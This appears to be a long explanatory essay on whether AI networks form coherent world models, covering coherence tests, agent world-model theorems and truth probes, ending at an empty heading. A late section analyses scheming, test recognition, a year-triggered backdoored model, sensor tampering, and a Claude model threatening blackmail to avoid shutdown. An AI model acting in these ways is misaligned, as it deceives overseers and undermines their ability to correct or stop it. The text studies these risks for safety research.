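Vafa and colleagues treat a world as a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state after each move. The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that for any two states in the smallest such description, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. This suggests two tests, one for each half of coherence.

The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model can identify, for two sequences that lead to different states, the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

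Formally, let sequences *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to states *q*₁ and *q*₂. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above some threshold, which is 1% in the main experiments. Let *B* be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂, and let *B*′ be the set of shortest continuations that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂. Then

distinction recall = share of *B* that the model accepts after *s*₁ but not after *s*₂

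distinction precision = share of *B*′ that is legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂

For compression, *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the same state, so everything in *B*′ is a mistake. A pair of sequences scores 1 if *B*′ is empty and 0 if it isn't. The Connect-4 predictor that ignores the board accepts everything after every sequence, so it gets a perfect score for compression and zero for distinction recall.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

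Vafa and colleagues trained three networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as compass directions on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes imitating traffic, and the third from random walks.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
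|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network also found the shortest possible route on 97% of new trips. The third network scored 100% on compression when the test covered only the next turn, and 50% when it covered whole continuations.

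The compression test is strict, though. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of sequences, and a single disagreement failed the pair. If each continuation has 50 turns, a pair has 1,500 chances to fail, so a disagreement on about one turn in 2,000 would fail half the pairs. A model with a good map and occasional errors could therefore score 0.50.

To check this, they collected the third network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and tried to draw a street map that fitted them. Their procedure used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The map still needed streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. About a fifth of the network's routes were invalid, but random errors alone don't explain the map, because when the researchers put random errors into a fifth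 of a set of correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Next they replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones. The table shows how often the taxi still reached its destination by a valid route.

| Turns replaced | None | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

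The network trained on shortest routes fails almost at once when it faces detours. But the network trained on random walks, which also produced the impossible map, copes with a detour at every second turn. A network can therefore fail these coherence tests and still be quite robust. This fits the finding that a network trained on Manhattan random walks can encode its position in a decodable form and use it when choosing turns.

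### Othello and chess

The same tests gave very different results for two Othello networks. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When a tenth of the moves were replaced by random legal ones, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed only 5%.

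The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, and strong players avoid most legal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) points out that training on good games gives a network no way to tell an illegal move from a merely bad one. The paper also objects that the threshold for accepting a move is arbitrary. A legal but terrible move might fall below 1%, which would lower the championship network's scores unfairly. But the threshold can't explain why the network itself chose illegal moves after the detours.

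Balogh and Jelasity's own test needs no threshold. They call a network sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves, and they try to find a counterexample by playing against it. Their attacker plays only legal moves, each time choosing the one that leads the network to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

None of their 24 chess networks was sound, although the ones trained on the most games made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary play. The attacker forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in less than 40% of games from familiar openings but 86% after 60 random moves. Training on random games therefore doesn't guarantee coherence, and a network trained on human games may look sound mainly because play stays close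 to familiar positions. Many of the networks also became unreliable soon after a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training, which would be surprising if they were tracking the board by the rules.

### Many local rules

One possible explanation is that these networks work out the board from many small rules instead of one general procedure. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report on the network trained on random games, describes one such rule. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it.

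The network also seems to find legal moves by applying many separate rules. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three of the later layers, individual neurons that are each tied to a single move detected about 75% of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely legal moves early in the game. According to the report, the network is most likely just a collection of independent rules, though a single compact algorithm alongside them hasn't been ruled out.

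Commenters on the report doubted that the network could have avoided relying on many local rules. Following the game move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. One commenter noted that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran them all at once. The objection is a good one, and the coherence tests support it, since the Othello network trained on random games passes them. Enough local rules, correcting one another, can form a coherent world model, but they make it harder to know where the model will fail because each rule can have its own exceptions.

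### What carries over to a new task

Compression and distinction test a model on the task it learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask instead whether a model relies on the same states when it learns something new. Their inductive bias probe tests which patterns a model tends to generalise from when it has few examples and, despite its name, doesn't read activations.

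For Othello, they gave each board a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises by board, two games that reach the same board should get the same prediction each time, and games that reach different boards should often get different ones. Writing *ŷ*(*x*) for the prediction on game *x*, the two scores are

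respects state = P(*ŷ*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*′)), when *x* and *x*′ reach the same board

distinguishes state = 1 − P(*ŷ*(*x*) = *ŷ*(*x*′)), when they reach different boards

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 and 0.62 after learning to make legal moves in Othello. A transformer with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello gave no advantage on either score.

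The Othello training was still useful. When the researchers trained both networks to say which colour had more discs, the one that had learned Othello was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. The Othello network had the board information, but didn't generalise from it by default when it had only a few examples.

The networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When researchers fine-tuned one network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded only legal moves, which can often be worked out from a roughly correct board.

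### Kepler, Newton and the length of memory

The best-known experiment in the 2025 study is about planets. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, which predicts where a planet will go. Newton explained them by a force that also applies to problems other than orbits:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

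They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. In five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, none of them Newton's. One was

*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which doesn't even depend on distance. The same search found the correct law every time when the predictions came from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. So the network could continue an orbit very accurately without having learned anything it could readily turn into a law of force.

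In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiment's design caused this failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, a linear formula recovered the coordinates only roughly (*R*² of 0.86), and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, the network couldn't have calculated distances or the forces that depend on them.

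They first switched to feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the past positions during training, which trained the network to correct for its errors. The new network predicted better than the old kind, but it still didn't represent forces precisely.

The last change was to shorten its memory. For a small time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give the next position **r** from the last two:

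**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) − *GM* **r**(*t*)/‖**r**(*t*)‖³ · Δ*t*²

where *M* is the mass of the sun. The last term is the pull of gravity. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something like it, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

| Positions the network sees | Force, *R*² of linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, *R*² of linear probe |
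|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

This is convincing evidence that transformers can learn a Newtonian representation, and that the earlier failure came from design choices, not a limit on what they can learn. It is weaker evidence about how they will use one, because Liu and colleagues showed that the force is decodable but didn't repeat the inductive bias probe. Their task was also easier, because the sun's pull followed the same formula with the same strength in every orbit.

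The network with the longer memory made better predictions, so developers who wanted only accurate forecasts would choose that network, which fits ellipses. Its model of ellipses may be perfectly coherent, but nothing in its training would show what happens when a rocket pushes the planet off course.

### Do these results apply to frontier models?

Most of these networks were small and learned from a single kind of data. Frontier models were trained on text about Newton's law, can reason in writing before they answer, and can check their work. This could make up for a patchy internal model, so we can't assume the taxi and Othello results apply to them. But those results do show that excellent performance on a task isn't evidence of coherence, whatever the model's size.

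In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. Different lists of statements can leave the same possible seatings, as "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" do. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one answer, but it scored only 0.21 for compression, which measures whether a model treats such equivalent lists alike. Its answer about whether a further statement was allowed usually depended on which of two equivalent lists it was given. The best compression score among the models tested, all of which are now old, was 0.53.

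In the planet study, Vafa and colleagues also tested newer models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the models' force estimates for the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and it partly measured whether a model would guess what the values meant.

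*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could use a structure they had to infer from the prompt. These models did better than open-weight models, especially when the structure was a simple line, but still made errors. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a similar pattern in planning. Language models identify the next state correctly more than 75% of the time, but rarely exceed 65% on whole procedures.

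The most recent evidence comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), in which researchers asked models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude to write their world models as programs. On well-defined games, every model wrote programs that ran. But the programs matched the reference in all three attempts for only 4 of 45 combinations of model and game, even though the researchers used identical prompts and turned off random sampling. In open-ended situations, Claude included chance in 10 of its 11 world models, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 11.

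Some of this variation is harmless, because a situation can have several reasonable descriptions. A program that a model writes may not match whatever guides its other answers, just as its stated beliefs may vary between prompts. None of these 2026 studies applies the compression and distinction tests to a frontier model's own predictions, so we still don't know how coherent such models are internally.

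### Reading one variable from a patchy model

Suppose the vault's predictor has one set of rules for break-ins through the door and another for break-ins through the roof, with no shared variable for the diamond. A probe trained on door break-ins might learn to read only the first set. It could then pass every test on new door break-ins but give meaningless outputs for roof break-ins.

A network can score high on accuracy and still have an incoherent world model. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) retrained the taxi network to predict several turns ahead and to keep its internal states consistent with the route. A probe's accuracy at locating the taxi rose from 93% to 97%, but compression precision rose only from 0.11 to 0.14.

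The probe's reading can also be correct but inconsistent with the network's output. Balogh and Jelasity induced illegal moves in their chess networks by trying to confuse the board probe. The board that the probe read usually still showed that the move was illegal, at least in the networks trained on the most games. Training the networks to report the board as well as the next move hardly made them sounder. However, Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the last layer, where information may no longer affect the output, and Karvonen's edits did change the moves of another chess network. Still, the result means that the vault's owners might correctly read "the diamond is gone" and not know what the predictor will forecast.

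The Othello networks tended to merge boards that allowed the same next moves, which also suggests that models are most likely to miss distinctions that don't affect what comes next. A real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same next few seconds of footage, so training a model to predict footage does little to make it distinguish them unless the difference shows up later in its training footage.

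The owners could test for some of these gaps by staging two different break-ins that leave the vault in the same condition, then checking that the probe gives the same reading and the predictor makes the same forecasts after both. They could do this only for break-ins they had thought of.

How much the remaining gaps matter depends on how the owners use the reading. An alarm that works only for the door is still useful. But if a planner's goal is defined by the same variable, the planner will score a plan as a success even if the diamond is lost through the roof, and a search over enough plans may well find such a plan.

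## Whether capable or dangerous agents must have world models

Networks can do very well on a task with a patchy world model, so perhaps a capable agent could do without one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued something similar in 1991, saying that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Many AI systems are "model-free" in a similar sense, because their designers train them to act but don't explicitly train them to predict the effects of their actions.

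*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues against Brooks's view. It proves that agents with a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model. The proof relies only on an agent's choices, so it also applies to model-free systems.

### Depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of an action's results never change. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest list, so "go to the vault, lock the east door, return to the charger" has a depth of 3.

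The failure rate, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal up to depth *n*,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 achieves it at least 60% of the time.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the vault's owners want to know how often a guard robot's command locks the east door, and the true probability is 0.3. They give the robot a goal it can meet either by pressing a red button and then having at most *k* of ten attempts to lock the door succeed, or by pressing a blue button and then having more than *k* of ten succeed. The buttons only commit the robot to one option.

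| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes (red) | Chance of more than *k* (blue) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

The best possible robot switches from blue to red at *k* = 3, so the owners can infer that the command works with a probability of about 0.3. A robot with a δ of 0.5 may choose an option that is only half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch anywhere from *k* = 2 to *k* = 4, and the owners' estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

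Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because the button press is one sub-goal and each attempt adds two. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result gives a full predictive world model. If *P* is a true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the error satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5, δ = 0 and *n* = 51, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent that succeeds a quarter as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.75) has the same bound for goals of depth *n* = 201. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a lot about its environment if it sometimes succeeds at very long tasks.

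Rare events are an exception. If the lock jams 1% of the time, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, so even a perfect agent's choices would be consistent with a lock that never jams. Agents don't have to learn about unlikely outcomes that hardly affect their goals, though these may be the accidents that worry their owners most.

### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents had trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

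| Depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked if the average failure rate was low. Going beyond depth 50 helped very little, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

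However, these agents planned with an explicit world model. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a world model from behaviour. The experiment doesn't test whether agents trained without a world model acquire one. The evidence that they do is the proof.

### When the next step is all that matters

A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals concern only the immediate result of the next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, no procedure can use its choices to bound the probability of any result.

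Suppose a robot has two switches and must light a lamp on its next move. It only needs to know which switch is at least as likely to work as the other. If it presses the left one, its owners learn that the right one is no better, but both might work 90% of the time or 1%. For the same reason, an agent trained on immediate approval doesn't need a predictive world model.

### What the policy doesn't show

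Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would encode a world model in the theorem's sense, since anyone could work out the probabilities from its entries. The table wouldn't contain a world model under the robot-vacuum definition.

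They also see a use for the result in safety. Developers could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it to check plans, and the model would become more accurate as the agent improved. The idea is attractive for guaranteed safe AI, which needs an accurate world model, but it would be hard to carry out. A world described by only 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million states, so there would be more than a trillion pairs of states to ask about for each action. The owners would also still have to solve the translation problem, because they would need to express "the diamond is gone" in a goal that the agent interprets correctly. Finally, the method only works if the agent tries to achieve the goals it is given, and an agent that was hiding what it knew could press the wrong button.

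### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that acts on a system to control an outcome, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. They called a regulator successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, measured by entropy.

Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. If a regulator sometimes heated and sometimes cooled in the same state, with different outcomes, it could make the outcome less variable by always choosing the action that leads to the more common of the two. The simplest regulator's actions are therefore a function of the system's state, which is what Conant and Ashby meant by calling it a model of the system.

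The flaw is that a constant function also qualifies as a model. A heater that is always off takes the same action in every state, but nobody would say it models the room. One commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a post by John Wentworth, imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that does nothing makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so it counts as a good regulator. Another commenter replied that "good" only meant good at keeping things regular. That answers the objection that the streets end up full of rubbish, but not the objection that a regulator can qualify by doing nothing.

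Thobani (2024) similarly argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this definition of a model is so permissive that the theorem is no evidence that agents need internal models. Conant and Ashby themselves worried that one could prove almost anything by adjusting the definition of a model. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, their paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

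Wentworth's repair makes the regulator store information before it knows its task. Suppose that any change in what it should expect of the system would change the best action in at least one possible task, and that it stores no more than it needs. Then it must store exactly what its observations reveal about the system. The theorem by Richens and colleagues has the same basic idea, that an agent needs a model to cope with a variety of tasks.

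*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. That interpretation is optional, and a simpler model might explain the regulator's behaviour better. The theorem is therefore about how we can describe agents, and it gives no reason to expect a probe to find those beliefs inside them.

### When the environment changes

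An agent may also have to cope with changes to the environment itself. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Tom Everitt, proves that any agent that still does well after a large enough variety of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, or model of what causes what. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

This requires more knowledge than achieving many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer in the vault always come on together. A robot can achieve any goal that involves them if it knows what sets them off. But to predict whether the buzzer will still sound after someone cuts the wire to the lamp, the robot must know whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp.

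### Agents that see only part of the world

Real agents don't see everything, and many act partly at random. Three works from 2026 extend the theorems to such agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also relaxes the requirement that the agent do well on every goal to a low failure rate on average.

Nayebi's proof turns goals into bets. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the vault will still be locked in an hour, and an agent bets on the less likely outcome with probability *w*. It wins with probability 0.9 − 0.8*w*, so its failure rate compared with the best possible bettor is 0.8*w*/0.9, or about 0.89*w*. A failure rate of 5% means that it bets on the less likely outcome less than 6% of the time. But if the chance is 52%, an agent with the same failure rate can bet on the less likely outcome 65% of the time. Competent agents therefore have to predict correctly when one outcome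 is much more likely, but they can remain ignorant when the odds are nearly even.

When an agent can't see the whole state, simple bets reveal only whether its prediction is above or below 50%. To recover the exact probability, researchers have to offer the same bet against lotteries with different odds. Nayebi also stresses that an agent needs only the knowledge that its tasks test. No theorem can show that it must distinguish between situations when the difference never affects its goals.

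*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original procedure to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could decide every either-or goal by tossing a coin, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The result also covers agents that see only part of the world, even when every state looks the same to them.

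Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" and explains that the result depends on how the goals are phrased. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent must know the odds of reaching those states, even if it can't tell when it has reached one. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing about the underlying world. A planner trained to produce good footage has a goal about observations, so the vault's owners can't conclude from its success that it knows anything about the diamond.

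*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) studies agents that have to work out which of several environments they are in. If two environments require different actions in the same place, an agent that does well in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them.

They tested this in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in half the runs the up and down controls are swapped without warning. An agent with no memory succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 75% to 88% for agents with some memory. When the agents first reached the fork, a linear probe couldn't predict from their activations whether the controls were swapped. After they tried one direction and came back, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for the agents with memory, but only half the time for the one without.

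### Which dangers need a world model

These theorems are about competence, but safety methods address dangerous behaviour, which doesn't always require the kind of competence the theorems describe.

Scheming is the most demanding case. A model schemes if it behaves well during training so that it can pursue different goals later. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives three conditions for this. The model must have a goal that extends beyond the next update to its parameters. It must understand that training is selecting it for an objective and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

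A scheming planner in the vault would leave the camera alone during training because it predicts that its owners would retrain it for tampering. To predict this, it needs a world model that covers the training process and the overseers as well as the vault.

The theorems don't prove that every capable agent has this knowledge. If a robot's tasks never depend on how its overseers react, it can do them perfectly without modelling the overseers. But an assistant that negotiates by email needs to predict people's reactions, and a language model can learn how AI training works from text. Counting on the most capable models to lack this knowledge would be unwise, although having it wouldn't give them a reason to scheme.

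Gaming a reward can require much less than a predictive world model. A simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball because it did so by chance and was rewarded. A more capable agent might plan the same trick in advance, and the danger would depend on a predictive world model only in that case.

Recognising a test falls between these cases. A model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere must have some internal state that differs between the two, much as the agents in the grid had to register which controls they had, but that state can be a simple label. The model with the planted fault, which turned harmful when its prompt gave the year as 2024, needed only to detect the year, not to represent why the year mattered or what anyone would do about its behaviour.

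So evidence that a model can recognise evaluations is not yet evidence that it is scheming. But it does make good behaviour in tests less reassuring, because the model could behave differently when it recognises a test. The agents' first visits to the fork suggest one remedy. Memory couldn't help them there, because they had seen nothing to indicate which controls they had. Similarly, a model couldn't treat a test differently from real use if the test contained no clue that it was a test. This is hard to achieve in a long test, because a single clue may be enough.

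| Danger | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Gaming a reward by chance | No world model, only behaviour that happens to score well |
| Behaving differently in tests | An internal state that separates tests from other situations |
| Planned tampering | Predictions of what the sensors will show after each action |
| Scheming | A lasting goal, and predictions of how training and overseers will respond |

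Behaviour alone may not show which of these produced it. The Claude model that threatened to expose a supervisor's affair may have predicted that the threat would prevent its shutdown, or it may have continued a familiar kind of story in which a character who knows someone's secret uses it against them.

### Needed only where it works?

If only a model with a world model can carry out a dangerous plan, then methods that depend on world models might be usable on every model that can carry one out. These methods wouldn't work on models without world models, but those models would also be less dangerous. The theorems give this argument some support. They imply that an agent that can reliably pursue many long-term goals must encode an accurate predictive model, and that this model must improve as the agent does.

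The argument works best when the danger and the method depend on the same knowledge. Utility indifference, for example, needs a planner that can forecast what the shutdown button does, and a planner would need the same forecast to plan to disable the button. A planner without it could still learn to avoid the button by trial and error, so the argument covers only planned resistance.

The argument from the theorems is much weaker for methods that read a model's knowledge, because a model the theorems cover could be capable of making dangerous plans even if its knowledge is unreadable.

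The danger and the method may also depend on different knowledge. To deceive its owners, a planner needs to predict what the camera will show and perhaps how the people watching it will respond, while an honest reporter needs a representation of the diamond. The argument about the Fermat test suggests that a planner could find a way to fool the camera even if it has no knowledge of the diamond to elicit, and Cifuentes's point about goals phrased in observations makes this more plausible.

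Finally, a dangerous agent doesn't have to be general. The theorems concern agents that can achieve many different goals, but an agent robbing a vault needs only one plan that works. It could model the camera's wiring accurately but little else in the vault. A method that relied on a complete and coherent world model would fail on this agent, even though it could defeat the camera.

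## Whether language models hold beliefs that can be measured

The theorems about capable agents show how to infer what an agent knows from its choices. People need another way to find out what an agent believes if it may be misleading them.

A language model could represent a claim without believing it, that is, without treating it as true. For example, it could represent that a diamond is gone because it is reading a story about a theft, or because a user has just said so.

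### Four standards for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is usually right about things the model ought to know. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where true statements are nearly always also widely believed and easy to check online, so a probe could be detecting any of these three properties.

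Coherence here means logical consistency between statements. A model that believes "the diamond is in the vault" should disbelieve "the diamond is not in the vault", and rewording either sentence shouldn't change what it believes. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model that believes it is odd should disbelieve that it is even. Coherence alone isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs, because what most people believe, or what is true in some imaginary world, can be just as consistent.

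Uniformity means that one method of reading the model's internal state works across subjects. A model that recorded truth differently for cities and for burglaries would still track the truth, but a probe trained on cities would not help a vault's owners detect a burglary. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly about what is useful to us.

Use means that the state guides the model's output as a belief would. This is hard to test because a belief's effect on the output depends on the model's goal. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

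Decision theorists usually infer a person's beliefs from choices, for instance by offering bets. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that this works for language models, which can't collect their winnings and may not care about money. They propose to look for beliefs in the model's activations, since researchers can inspect and edit every one.

Interpretationists disagree that an internal state is needed for a model to have beliefs. On their view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

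### A search for truth without labels

Early work on internal beliefs tried to find them by their logic. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without telling it any correct answers. They took a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and gave the model two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". After subtracting the average activations for each kind of answer, they trained a linear probe to turn the activations for each version into a probability that it was true. If these probabilities are *p*⁺ for "yes" and *p*⁻ for "no", the loss on one question is

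[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. When Burns and colleagues first showed one model wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%, so it seemed to have found something that the misleading prompt didn't change.

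But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question contains the word "banana", can satisfy the loss just as truth can. Let *h* be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The two always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

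The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that any of them are linear or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether training finds them in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Probes meant to tell whether a review was positive fell to 50% accuracy, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what someone called Alice thought of the review, and the probes learned to detect Alice's opinion.

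The experiment with Alice is the more worrying for safety. The conclusions a person would reach are as consistent as the truth, so minimizing the consistency loss does not select for an honest reporter over a human simulator. Burns and colleagues' consistency term also matters less than it seemed to, since standard methods that look for the most prominent difference between the two versions do almost as well without it.

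### Directions that separate true from false

Probes trained on correct answers had problems too. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested one such probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, which could distinguish true sentences from false ones but had not been trained on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, adding sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" lowered its accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training it on some negated sentences didn't fix this.

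Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a likely reason. They gave Llama-2 models simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, and looked for directions in the activations that separated true statements from false ones. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for plain statements about cities was nearly perpendicular to the direction for negated ones.

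If the model also represents how closely two things are associated, a probe trained only on affirmative statements will pick up some of this association along with truth. Beijing and China, for example, are closely associated, whether the statement is "Beijing is in China", which is true, or "Beijing is not in China", which is false. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels out most of the association, and Marks and Tegmark's probes did generalise better after such training. In the larger models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations.

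They also tested whether the 13-billion-parameter model uses the truth direction when it labels statements. They gave it a few statements labelled true or false, followed by a new one, and shifted its activations along that direction. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as it does a true one, the best direction scored 0.85. On the equivalent scale for making the model label true statements "false", it scored 0.97.

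These are large effects, but a control experiment makes them harder to interpret. A direction that separated likely text from unlikely text, with no factual statements involved, scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood are correlated in plain statements about translations, so shifting either one could change the label. The truth probes did work on negated statements, where the true sentence is usually the less likely one, so they weren't just measuring likelihood. Marks and Tegmark say they can't separate truth from common belief.

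A later study, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), tested whether there is one truth direction or many. The researchers trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logic, ethics and facts within fiction, and each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But on two kinds of lie, the probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected.

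A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on all of them, so a general truth direction exists. But pushing activations along it made the model slightly worse at choosing correct answers, while pushing along directions specific to one subject made it better. The direction that best meets the standard of uniformity seems to do badly on the standard of use. This matters for reading beliefs because a direction the model doesn't rely on could stop matching the truth without affecting anything the model does.

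### Lie detectors in 2026

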